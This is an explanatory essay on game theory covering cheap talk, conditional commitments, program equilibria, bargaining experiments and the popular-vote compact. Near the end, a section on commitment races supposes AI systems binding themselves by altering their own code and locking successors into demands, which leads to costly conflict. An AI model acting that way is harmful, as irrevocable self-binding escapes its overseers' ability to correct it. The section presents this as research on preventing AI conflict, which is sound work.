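How much this supports Aumann's argument depends on how likely the speaker is to be someone who would never cooperate. Firm 2 needs to be 90 percent sure that Firm 1 will invest, and in the model it has a 20 percent chance of facing a firm that won't. If that chance were 5 percent, investment by Firm 2 and a low-cost Firm 1 would be an equilibrium without any talk. An announcement still couldn't reveal Firm 1's cost, but it might help the two firms expect that equilibrium rather than the one in which nobody invests.

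### Shared language and limited reasoning

Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, reaches a similar conclusion for games without private information. In this model, a listener can take a message literally or ignore it, but never takes it to mean the opposite. Lo then repeatedly removes strategies that are never better than some alternative and are sometimes worse.

In the battle of the sexes, this leaves a single outcome when only Row speaks. A Row that is going to the ballet has no reason to say "fights", since if the word has any effect, it sends Column to the wrong place. Column can work this out and so takes Row literally, and Row then names its favourite. But in an investment game with the same structure as the stag hunt, the reasoning stops after one step. Every speaker says "invest", including those who won't, because if the word has any effect, it makes the listener more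 likely to invest, which every speaker wants. Column therefore learns nothing from hearing it, and every outcome remains possible, including the good one. Lo thus shows only that talk cannot guarantee the good outcome. This is still a serious problem for Farrell's test, which was meant to establish that the listener could safely believe the speaker.

An announcement can also be useful when it reveals only part of what the speaker will do. Lo describes a couple, Row and Column, who both do badly if they stay at home. If they go out, Column wants to be at the same place as Row, and Row wants to be somewhere else. Row can credibly say that it is going out, but not where. In Lo's model, this is enough to guarantee each of them a payoff of at least 2, compared with 1 at home.

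Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* also defends talk, but without assuming that players reason perfectly. In its model, people think only a few steps ahead. The simplest player, who is imaginary, acts at random but tells the truth about what they will do. A one-step player thinks everyone else is like that, a two-step player thinks everyone else is a one-step player, and so on. The model also assumes that people prefer honesty when lying would gain them nothing.

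In the stag hunt, a one-step listener believes the speaker, so it hunts the stag if it hears "stag". A one-step speaker expects the listener to ignore the message and choose at random. At even odds the hare is the better choice, so this speaker hunts hare, and it says so truthfully because it expects a lie to achieve nothing. A two-step speaker expects the listener to believe it, so it says "stag" and hunts the stag. So no speaker in this population says "stag" while planning to hunt hare.

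Aumann's troublesome speaker, who expects to have a little influence but not enough, therefore never appears. Whether such speakers exist in real life is partly an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the setting. A plain announcement has a reasonable chance of calming both players if Column's only worry is that Row may be nervous about Column, but it is much less useful if Column suspects that Row has its own reasons never to hunt the stag.

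### One speaker or two in the battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes, either player can make a credible announcement if the other stays quiet, but both may want to speak. Farrell studied this problem in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), using the case of two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one.

As Ellingsen and Östling describe the model, the players make claims at the same time. If the claims fit together, the players do what they claimed. If not, they play the equilibrium they would have played without talking. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, explains that the firms' claims fit together when one says "in" and the other says "out". He also points out the unusual assumption that a firm staying out does better if its rival enters than if neither does. The battle of the sexes has the same feature, since meeting at the other player's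 favourite place is still better than missing each other.

If nobody talks, the players randomise as before, meeting 4/9 of the time and expecting 2/3 each.

Now let each player either claim its favourite place or offer to go to the other's. Let *r* be the probability that a player claims its favourite. Row's expected payoffs are as follows:

- If Row claims the fights, it gets 2 when Column gives way and 2/3 when Column claims the ballet, so it expects 2(1 − *r*) + (2/3)*r*.
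- If Row gives way, it gets 1 when Column claims the ballet and 2/3 when Column gives way too, so it expects *r* + (2/3)(1 − *r*).

In an equilibrium where both players randomise in the same way, Row's two options must have equal expected payoffs, or Row would always choose the better one. The payoffs are equal when *r* is 4/5. Row and Column then each expect 4/5 + (2/3)(1/5) = 14/15.

The claims are compatible when exactly one player gives way, which has probability 2 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.32. In the other 68 percent of cases, the players return to the old equilibrium and still meet 4/9 of the time, which adds about 0.30. The total probability that they meet is 28/45, or about 0.62.

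If the first round of claims fails, the players can try again. But a second chance makes disagreement less harmful, so they claim their favourites more often in the first round, with probability 16/17. This cancels most of the benefit of the second round.

| | Chance of meeting | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody speaks** | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Both speak, one round** | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
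| **Both speak, up to two rounds** | 0.66 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| **Only Row speaks** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

However many rounds the players have, each player's payoff stays below 1 and the chance of meeting stays below 2/3. Farrell found that talk cannot bring complete coordination in such games if the players' interests conflict even slightly, and a bigger conflict makes coordination less likely. Suppose a player gets *f* for meeting at its favourite place and 1 for meeting at the other's. By the same calculation, the chance of meeting approaches 2/(1 + *f*) as the number of rounds grows. This is about 95 percent if *f* is 1.1 but only 40 percent if *f* is 4.

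If only Row speaks, the division is unequal, but Column gets 1, which is more than the 14/15 it would expect if both spoke once. Column benefits from being able to speak only if Row can't. Farrell and Rabin report a related result of Rabin's for games in general. With enough rounds of talk, each player expects at least as much in every plausible equilibrium as it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because it can always give up and let the other choose.

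In principle, the players could use a fair method that guarantees they meet. They could each say "odd" or "even" at the same moment, then go to the fights if the words match and to the ballet if they don't, which would give each player an expected payoff of 1.5. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would do this without prior arrangement, and expect each player to argue for their own favourite instead. They compare the result to two people on a pavement who keep stepping aside in the same direction. When it isn't clear who is in charge, a fixed social convention may serve the players better than talking.

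These figures also assume that the players follow equilibrium strategies exactly. *Let's talk it over* reworks Farrell's model with players who think only a few steps ahead, and concludes that their apparent agreements don't reflect a full meeting of minds. Crawford says such players are likely to coordinate more often than Farrell's unless their preferences are very close, though they don't always succeed. In the laboratory, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) found that letting one player speak worked best, as the theory predicts.

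Having only one speaker is less certain to help when players don't know how strong each other's preferences are. Ganguly and Ray (2023) study a battle of the sexes in which preferences are private and the players talk about those preferences rather than their plans. They show that if only one player talks, there is no equilibrium in which that player is truthful and the players' actions depend meaningfully on what was said.

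In the stag hunt, it may be better for both players to speak. Each wants the other to hunt the stag, so a second announcement can add reassurance without conflicting with the first. In Ellingsen and Östling's model, a one-step player who speaks alone hunts hare because it has heard nothing from the other player. If both speak, the same player may hear "stag", believe it and hunt the stag.

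## The case for conditional commitments

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players won't cooperate even if they can announce an action or bind themselves to one. But Row could also make a conditional commitment, promising to cooperate only if Column does.

Row can get Column to cooperate only by making its own action or payment depend on Column's choice. If Row fixes its action in advance, or the odds of each action, Column always gains a point by defecting. Suppose instead that Column moves first and Row has committed to copying the move. Column now gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both cooperate. The commitment must be binding, because Row could get 4 by defecting after Column cooperates, but a penalty of slightly more than 1 is enough to prevent this.

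People who deal with each other repeatedly can get this effect without a commitment device, by cooperating only with those who cooperated last time. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a draft of an article published in 2010, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues ask how much players can achieve if they meet only once. They point out that conditional commitments are common in business. A party to a contract binds itself only if the other party does too. A shop that sells a television for $500 and promises to match any competitor's price makes its own price depend on its rivals' prices. Rivals then have little reason to charge less, because a lower price won't win customers from the shop. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such promises make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, which solves the sellers' prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense.

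### When both sides set conditions

Copying the other player works if one of them moves first. If both make their actions conditional on each other, their commitments may contradict each other or fail to determine the outcome. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible. If the retailers took turns undercutting each other, they would never finish.

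The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the commitments, which don't determine which one occurs. If Row commits to matching and Column to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent, because their actions would have to be both the same and different.

In 1971, the game theorist Nigel Howard built an endless hierarchy of rules, in which the rules at each level respond to the rules one level below. Kalai and colleagues think such hierarchies have not proved useful in applications. They instead let each player respond to the other's commitment rather than to the other's eventual action.

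In this model, each player picks a commitment device from a known list. Each device *d* has a response function *r_d*, which gives an action for each device the other player might pick. If Row picks *d* and Column picks *e*, Row's action is *r_d*(*e*) and Column's is *r_e*(*d*). Both devices are fixed before either action is determined, so the actions don't depend on each other in a circle.

A newspaper could apply this to the retailers by accepting only advertisements that include a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both retailers post $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. Each can now keep its promise, although neither sells for less than the other.

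### Flexible and tough lawyers

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the model with a divorce in which the spouses face a prisoner's dilemma. Each can hire a lawyer, and lawyers can recognise each other's type. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. A spouse can also do without a lawyer and choose an action in person. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the game looks like this:

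| | Column: flexible lawyer | Column: tough lawyer | Column: cooperates in person | Column: defects in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: cooperates in person** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row: defects in person** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column hires a flexible lawyer, Row gets 3 by hiring one too and at most 1 otherwise. If Column does anything else, a flexible lawyer still does as well for Row as any other choice. Neither Row nor Column therefore takes any risk by hiring one. If both do, they cooperate, and if either spouse switched to something else, the other's lawyer would defect.

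Kalai and colleagues call this a dominant strategy equilibrium, but the table shows the dominance is weak. If Column hires a tough lawyer, Row gets 1 whether Row hires a flexible lawyer, hires a tough lawyer or defects in person. Two tough lawyers are therefore an equilibrium too. If the spouses start there, neither would gain or lose by switching alone to a flexible lawyer.

The flexible lawyer also defects against a spouse who plans to cooperate in person but has made no commitment, because the lawyer can't tell whether an uncommitted spouse plans to cooperate or defect.

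### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues also prove a much more general result, which they call a folk theorem after similar results about repeated games. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, they construct a single commitment game in which every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs results from some Nash equilibrium. Either player can decline to commit and simply choose an action, and the other player's device can't respond to the action chosen.

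A pair of payoffs is feasible if some lottery over the cells of the original game gives the players those payoffs on average. The pair is individually rational if each player gets at least its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it plays its best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects holds the other to 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so it is individually rational, but an outcome that gives one player 4 and the other 0 is not. In the battle of the sexes, Column can hold Row to 2/3 by going to the fights a third of the time, so an individually rational outcome must give each player at least 2/3.

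Another of their examples shows why the theorem requires lotteries. Two firms each decide whether to enter a market. If both enter, each earns 1. A firm that enters alone earns 10, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Entering is always more profitable, so both enter. They would each expect to earn 5 if they tossed a coin to decide which one enters, but they would need a coin that neither can rig, and the loser would have to stay out against its own interest.

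In the commitment game, each firm submits a plan, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans are identical, a computer adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to pick the outcome. Suppose both plans give the market to Firm 1 if the fractional part is below 0.5 and to Firm 2 otherwise. If the firms submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the fractional part is 0.3, so Firm 1 enters and Firm 2 stays out.

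This is a jointly controlled lottery. If either firm picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever number the other submits. The "odd or even" method for the battle of the sexes used the same principle, but both players were happy to go along with the result there, whereas here the commitment has to bind the loser to it.

If the plans differ, each firm plays its fallback action. In the equilibrium the fallback is to enter, so a firm that submits a different plan gets at most 1 instead of an expected 5. In other games, the fallback is whatever holds the other player to its minmax payoff. Setting up the game requires only a list of the available actions, so someone who knew nothing about the players' payoffs could do it.

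### Programs that read each other

Computer programs make natural commitment devices because a program is both a set of instructions and a text that another program can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used this to get cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The players submit programs, and each program can read the other before it chooses an action. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the two programs are identical and defects otherwise, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Comparing two texts doesn't require running either program, so the programs always reach a decision.

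Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for any number of players. Each program checks all the others, and if one is different, the rest hold its owner to the minmax payoff. His result covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. In the market with room for one firm, Kalai and colleagues calculate that independent randomising gives each firm at most 2 7/9 if both get the same payoff, compared with 5 from the joint lottery.

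Checking for identical code is a poor way to recognise a cooperative partner. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls the resulting equilibria "extremely fragile". If two communities write slightly different versions of the program, the versions will defect against each other, even if they behave identically against every other program.

One remedy is a program known as FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, using Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself. FairBot's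 rule ensures that if it is provable that both FairBots cooperate, then they do. By the theorem, their cooperation is therefore provable, so they cooperate. Their code doesn't need to be identical, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice, so Lin and colleagues have language models read the programs instead.

Another remedy is to run the other program and see what it does. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another. After 20 runs on average, one of them cooperates immediately, and all the earlier ones copy it. A program that always defects against this one gets 4 only 5 percent of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.15 on average, so its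 owner would do much better to cooperate.

With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, which would each simulate two more, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine when the simulations stop. The programs can then support any feasible payoffs above the players' minmax payoffs. Cooper and colleagues also show that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

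### Which condition to declare

A drawback of the folk theorem is that it allows so many outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row could submit a plan in which both players cooperate a third of the time and only Column cooperates otherwise. Row's expected payoff would be 3 2/3 and Column's exactly 1. The plan is individually rational, so it is an equilibrium of the commitment game, just like mutual cooperation. But if Row submits this plan and Column submits mutual cooperation, the plans don't match and both players get 1.

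The players thus face something closer to the battle of the sexes than a prisoner's dilemma, since they have to coordinate on a condition. Row's lopsided plan also amounts to a threat to defect unless Column accepts it, and such demands are central to the argument that commitments cause conflict. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, under their construction, players need substantial coordination to get more than their minmax payoffs.

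They suggest players could adopt a default plan, such as the one with the highest total payoff. Choosing the highest total works well in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation totals 6 and no other outcome totals more than 4. It is less helpful in the battle of the sexes, where both meetings total 3, so the players would need a further rule, such as an even lottery between them.

Conditional commitments can create a good equilibrium, and ordinary talk can help the players find it. In the prisoner's dilemma without commitments, talk achieves nothing because an announcement of "cooperate" isn't self-committing, meaning that the speaker would rather defect even if believed. But a player who announces which conditional plan it will submit does want to submit it if the other player believes the announcement and submits the same plan. The players may still argue about whose favourite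 plan to choose.

### Seeing the other side's commitment

The flexible lawyer cooperates only because it can recognise another flexible lawyer. Researchers disagree about what happens when commitment devices are hidden. Kalai and colleagues report that one earlier study argued that secretly delegating a decision can't really change a game's equilibrium, while another found that it can change payoffs drastically if one restricts which equilibria count as reasonable.

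DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, point out that a player who shows its source code must still convince the other side that this code controls its behaviour. Separately trained neural networks may also be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. They suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other's code and report only what the agents' commitment devices had decided. If a copy tried to send out anything else that another agent had refused to reveal, the box would delete its contents. This is a proposal for future technology; they say neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough to meet the assumptions of their model.

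A commitment is easier to inspect when it is a simple public document. A newspaper advertisement or a state law can be conditional, and the other side can read it without understanding the whole mind or organisation behind it. Whether the law or the courts will make the author honour the text is a separate question.

### Private information

Players often know things that others don't, and a commitment can sometimes convey this information. In an example by Kalai and colleagues, two hunters start at different places, and a prize is at one of those places or at a third. Each hunter knows only whether the prize is at their own starting place, and each wins $1 only if both choose the right place. Without communication, each can expect to win at most 2/3 of a dollar.

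Now let each hunter choose between a stubborn device, which keeps them at their own place, and a flexible one. The flexible device joins a stubborn hunter, but goes to the third place if the other hunter is flexible too. If each hunter chooses the stubborn device when the prize is at their own place and the flexible one otherwise, both always end up at the prize.

This works because the hunters have nothing to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider a case in which revealing the truth is dangerous. Country 1 proposes how to divide a territory worth 1, and Country 2 can accept or go to war. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Suppose, for illustration, that Country 2 has a 60 percent chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30 percent chance if it is weak, that fighting reduces each country's payoff by 0.1, and that Country 1 thinks the army has a 20 percent chance of being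 strong.

War is worth 0.5 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. If Country 1 offers 0.5, it always avoids war and keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when Country 2 is weak and gets 0.3 from war when Country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.7. So it offers 0.2, and a strong Country 2 fights.

A strong Country 2 could invite inspectors to see its army, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, and Country 1 would then attack it. Country 2 is better off keeping quiet and fighting. If a strong country could show only its strength, it would invite the inspectors, and Country 1 would infer that a country that refused them was weak.

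DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure itself conditional. Country 2 lets the inspectors in only if Country 1 has committed to making a suitable offer and to not exploiting the weak point. If a strong Country 2 gets 0.6 this way, Country 1 keeps 0.4, and each gets 0.1 more than it would from war.

They prove that with devices like these, any feasible payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it down to, given what that player knows. The players must be able to prove what they reveal, so that a weak army can't pose as a strong one. Again, more than one set of terms satisfies the theorem. If a weak Country 2 gets 0.3 and a strong one 0.6, Country 1 expects 0.64, which is less than the 0.7 it expected from its risky offer. If they get 0.2 and 0.5 instead, Country 1 expects 0.74. Both arrangements prevent war, but Country 1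 would push for the second.

### Promising to pay

A promise to pay someone for cooperating is conditional too, and it seems simpler than a device that reads other devices. But Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, found that such promises need not lead to an efficient outcome, even if everyone has full information and every promise is binding. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which two people decide whether to contribute to something they both use:

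| | Column: Contribute | Column: Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row: Don't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. A player who then stopped contributing would get 4 from the game but lose the other's payment of 2, so neither gains by stopping, and the promises appear to have solved the problem.

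However, the players choose their promises before they play, and Row can do better with a different one. Suppose Column still promises 2, but Row promises to pay Column 1.10 for each contribution that either of them makes. The payoffs become:

| | Column: Contribute | Column: Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Contribute** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row: Don't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Row now does better by not contributing, whatever Column does. Column knows this and contributes, because 0.1 is better than nothing. One part of Row's promise penalises Row for contributing, and the other pays Column just enough to make contributing alone worthwhile. Row gets 2.9 instead of 2.

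Column could do the same to Row. Jackson and Wilkie show that a player can secure almost 3 in this game whatever the other has promised, because it can cancel the other's promised payments by promising the same amounts back. For both players to get that much, the game would have to yield a total of almost 6, but it never yields more than 4. So no fixed pair of promises is stable. In the equilibria of this game, the players randomise over their promises and the outcome is inefficient.

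This is consistent with the commitment folk theorem, because here the players commit only to payments, and each promise stands whatever the other player promises. The theorem's devices also fix what a player does, and they depend on the other player's commitment. If Column could commit to contributing only if Row's sole promise was to pay 2 for Column's contribution, Row's trick would make Column stop contributing, and Row would get at most 0.

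Limiting what people may promise can also help. Jackson and Wilkie note that earlier studies reached efficient outcomes by allowing only payments that match the other person's contribution, which rules out Row's penalty on itself. Timing matters too. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that making promises in turn supports more efficient outcomes of a certain kind than making them simultaneously. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* describes an experiment in which players could promise payments only for the other's cooperation. In its games, the payments that make mutual cooperation possible turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, so the players still have to coordinate.

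### The National Popular Vote compact

American states are attempting a conditional commitment on a large scale. A presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and most states give all of theirs to the candidate who wins the state. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member state passes a law to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote instead, but only once the members together hold at least 270.

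Virginia joined the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in April 2026 (Lopez, *Virginia joins a national effort*, NPR, 2026). This brought the membership to 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, according to *From Policy to Local Conversations* by the League of Women Voters, which supports the compact. In September the members were still 48 votes short of the required 270, according to *The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* (2026), an America First Policy Institute brief that opposes it.

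The compact avoids the retailers' circularity because each state's law depends on which laws other states have passed, not on how their electors vote. The laws are public and easy to inspect, and they all contain the same condition, so the states don't have to agree on a new one each time a member joins. The threshold also protects early members. Without it, a state that gave its votes to the national winner on its own might help elect a candidate its voters had rejected, while the other states kept awarding their votes as before.

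But a law that has no effect until the threshold is met also gives a state little reason to hurry. A state that joins early gains and loses nothing unless others follow. States have been passing these laws since 2007 (Pingel and Burdett, 2026, *Bill Analysis*). Ballotpedia's *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* lists Minnesota's decision in May 2023 and Maine's in April 2024 as the latest two before Virginia's, so recent progress has been about one state a year at best. The campaign's status page, National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, names six promising states with a total of 65 votes, more than the 48 still needed.

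It is also unclear whether all the states would gain. Members with 270 votes would decide every election, so the electoral votes of the other states, which never agreed to this, would no longer affect the result. Even some members might regret joining. The America First Policy Institute complains that if the compact had been in force, mostly Democratic states would have had to give their electoral votes to Donald Trump. The commitment requires this, but a state would be most tempted to break it in such a case. The institute expects severe legal and constitutional challenges as soon as the compact takes effect, so the courts may have to decide whether the commitment holds.

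## The case that commitments cause conflict

In the battle of the sexes, either player can get its favourite evening by committing first. But if both commit to their own favourites at the same time, each spends the evening alone and gets 0. Each had a sound reason to commit, because the other would have given way if it had seen the commitment in time.

Sceptics expect commitments to cause conflict wherever several agents can commit and want different things. A commitment coordinates other agents because they adapt to it, but this also lets the committed agent set terms in its own favour. Every agent therefore has a reason to commit, and some of their commitments will be incompatible. The objection applies to bargaining, where each side wants more of the same thing, but not to the stag hunt, because a hunter who commits to hunting the stag claims nothing at the other's expense.

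### Dividing 10

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) presents a formal model of how attempts at commitment can prevent agreement. Two bargainers each decide whether to attempt a commitment before they know how hard it will be to back down. They may then fail to agree even though both are rational and would have preferred a deal.

In a simple version, two players divide 10, and each may try to commit to taking 8. An attempt holds with probability *q*. If both attempts hold, the players get nothing. If only one holds, that player gets 8 and the other gets 2. If neither holds, they get 5 each.

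Suppose first that Column does not try. Row gets 5 by holding back and 8*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 3*q* by trying, so trying is always better for Row.

Now suppose Column does try.

- If Row holds back, it gets 2 when Column's attempt holds and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 − 3*q*.
- If Row tries too, it gets 8 when only its own attempt holds, 2 when only Column's does, 5 when neither does and 0 when both do. This averages 5 − 5*q*².

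Trying is better when 5*q*² is less than 3*q*, which means when *q* is below 0.6. At *q* = 0.5, the expected payoffs are:

| | Column: holds back | Column: tries |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: holds back** | 5, 5 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| **Row: tries** | 6.5, 3.5 | 3.75, 3.75 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players try, a quarter of the bargains fail, and each expects 3.75 where restraint would have given 5.

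More reliable commitments don't necessarily help. When *q* is above 0.6, a player does better to hold back if the rival is certain to try to commit, so one player could try while the other holds back, and no bargain would fail. But each would rather be the one who tries. If they have no way to settle who should give way and they randomise, each tries with probability 0.6/*q*. Both attempts then hold 36 percent of the time, however reliable the commitments are, and each player's expected payoff is 3.2.

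The demand of 8 was fixed here, but real bargainers choose how much to ask for. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models this choice in a setting where commitments may fail and players may also wait. According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), that model has a unique equilibrium, in which both players try to commit to getting everything.

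The numbers above suggest why. If the two demands already conflict, a player loses nothing by raising its own, and gets more whenever only its own commitment holds. Committing to 5 has little appeal, because a player who waits would get 5 from an uncommitted rival anyway, and could still take what was left if the rival had committed to more. Once the rival is demanding all 10, a player who gives way gets nothing, so attempting to commit is worthwhile at any *q* below 1. At *q* = 0.9, 81 percent of bargains fail and each player's expected payoff is 0.95.

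These results depend on nobody knowing in advance whether a commitment will hold. Chlaß and Miettinen point to models by Abhinay Muthoo in which players choose whether to back down and everyone knows what each player would lose by doing so. The players in those models reach an efficient agreement, and commitments typically affect only who gets what. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest for commitments of uncertain strength, which Schelling thought were the usual kind.

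### An experiment with 12 euros

Chlaß and Miettinen, whose paper the Helsinki Graduate School of Economics published, also tested how people use the power to commit. They had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros in pairs, over 16 rounds with a new partner each time. One player, the proposer, offered a division, and the other, the responder, set the smallest share it would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder got nothing. There were three versions:

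- In the first, nobody could commit, and the proposer made an offer without seeing the responder's minimum.
- In the second, only the responder could commit. Its minimum was binding, and the proposer saw it before making an offer.
- In the third, both players committed to a minimum at the same time, and then saw each other's before the offer.

Players who cared only about money would divide it very unequally. Without commitment, the proposer would take all 12, because the responder would accept anything. If only the responder could commit, it would demand 10 and get it. If both could, the proposer would do best not to commit and then to offer whatever the responder had committed to, so the responder would again get 10.

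Responders did use their power, but not one of them committed to 10. Their commitments averaged 6.4, close to an even split. When both sides could commit, almost all of them eventually settled on 5 or 6. By the last round, the estimated average payoffs in euros were:

| Who could commit | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| **Responder only** | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| **Both** | 6.1 | 6.0 |

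(The figures come from fitted trends, which is why the last pair adds up to slightly more than 12.)

Commitment also made agreement more common, the opposite of what the sceptical view predicts. By the end, pairs agreed about 21 percentage points more often when the responder could commit than when neither side could, and about 26 points more often when both could. Almost every pair with commitments was reaching a deal by then, which implies that roughly a quarter of bargains without them still failed.

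One explanation is that people punish greedy commitments. In a model that Chlaß and Miettinen find fits the data quite well, a proposer who faces a commitment to more than half the money becomes spiteful and counts each euro the responder gets as a loss of two thirds of a euro. If the responder commits to 7, the proposer is left with 5, so agreeing is worth 5 − 4.67 = 0.33, while failing to agree is worth 2. The proposer therefore lets the deal collapse, and the responder does better to ask for 6, much as if the proposer had also made a commitment.

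The experiment doesn't refute the models above, because its commitments never failed by chance, which is what causes trouble in those models. The players also had an obvious fair division to aim for and 16 rounds to learn, while bargainers in a single crisis have no such practice. Agreement in the commitment versions rose by one or two points per round. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a less reassuring experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong (2024), in which responders chose both a minimum and a cost for backing down from it. Responders didn't adjust their commitments when they had information about what the proposer had committed to, so the risk of a clash apparently didn't restrain them.

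### Commitment races

The players in these examples commit simultaneously because the rules require it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that some agents would rush into this position even without such a rule, each trying to commit before the others.

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever giving in is the better option from that point on, and it threatens others if it expects them to give in. He calls these agents both cowards and bullies. When the stakes are high enough to outweigh any damage to their reputations, whoever commits first can largely control the rest.

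Whether an agent commits "first" here depends more on what it knows when it chooses than on when it chooses. In the division of 10, once Row learns that Column is firmly committed to 8, the best Row can get is 2. If Row had committed before finding out, it might have got 8. An agent in this position has a reason to avoid learning what others have done until it has made its own commitments.

Row may even have a reason to avoid thinking. If agents can predict each other well, Row might discover Column's commitment by reasoning about how Column would behave, so Row is tempted to commit before reasoning that far. Some decision theorists favour "updateless" agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they learned anything. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and thinks agents have strong incentives to do it early. An agent that does so commits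 when it understands the situation least.

Commitments made with good intentions may still cause conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. Suppose the two systems, Row and Column, are dividing 10 units of something, and Column has no use for more than 5. The Nash bargaining solution, a well-known standard of fairness, maximizes the product of their gains, which gives 5 to each. Another standard, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two thirds, so Row gets about 6.7 and Column about 3.3. If Row has committed to fighting anyone who offers it less than 6.7, and Column to fighting anyone who offers it less than 5, they will fight, and each will regard the other as the bully.

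An obvious objection is that capable agents would foresee this problem and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo answers that agents are under pressure to commit before they have learned enough to do so wisely. All of them would benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. Others object that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people can hardly bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by altering its code, and that such fights do happen among humans, especially where no authority governs them. Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to join such a race would be too foolish to do harm, and he says only that he hopes so. He was not certain that the problem was a big one, and some critics still expect a sufficiently intelligent system to solve it easily.

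Agents may not be able to avoid conflict by making their demands conditional. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, explains why in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Either could promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But an AI known to back down in this way gives the other a reason to demand more, so both may prefer not to make that promise.

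Kokotajlo identifies an incentive but says little about how often agents would act on it. The danger of collision also depends on agents being able to bind themselves faster than they can observe each other. If the second agent sees a commitment as soon as the first makes it, the second can give way, and the result is unequal but peaceful. Protocols that put commitments in order, or make them wait before they become binding, are meant to close this gap.

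### Making a collision less costly

Another remedy aims to reduce the harm when bargaining fails, without changing how anyone bargains. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) study players who delegate a game and can change their delegates' instructions beforehand. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no player worse off than the original instructions would have, however the delegates would have played.

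In their example, two countries discover oil in a desert between them. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is always the better choice. The payoffs when both or neither have armies are:
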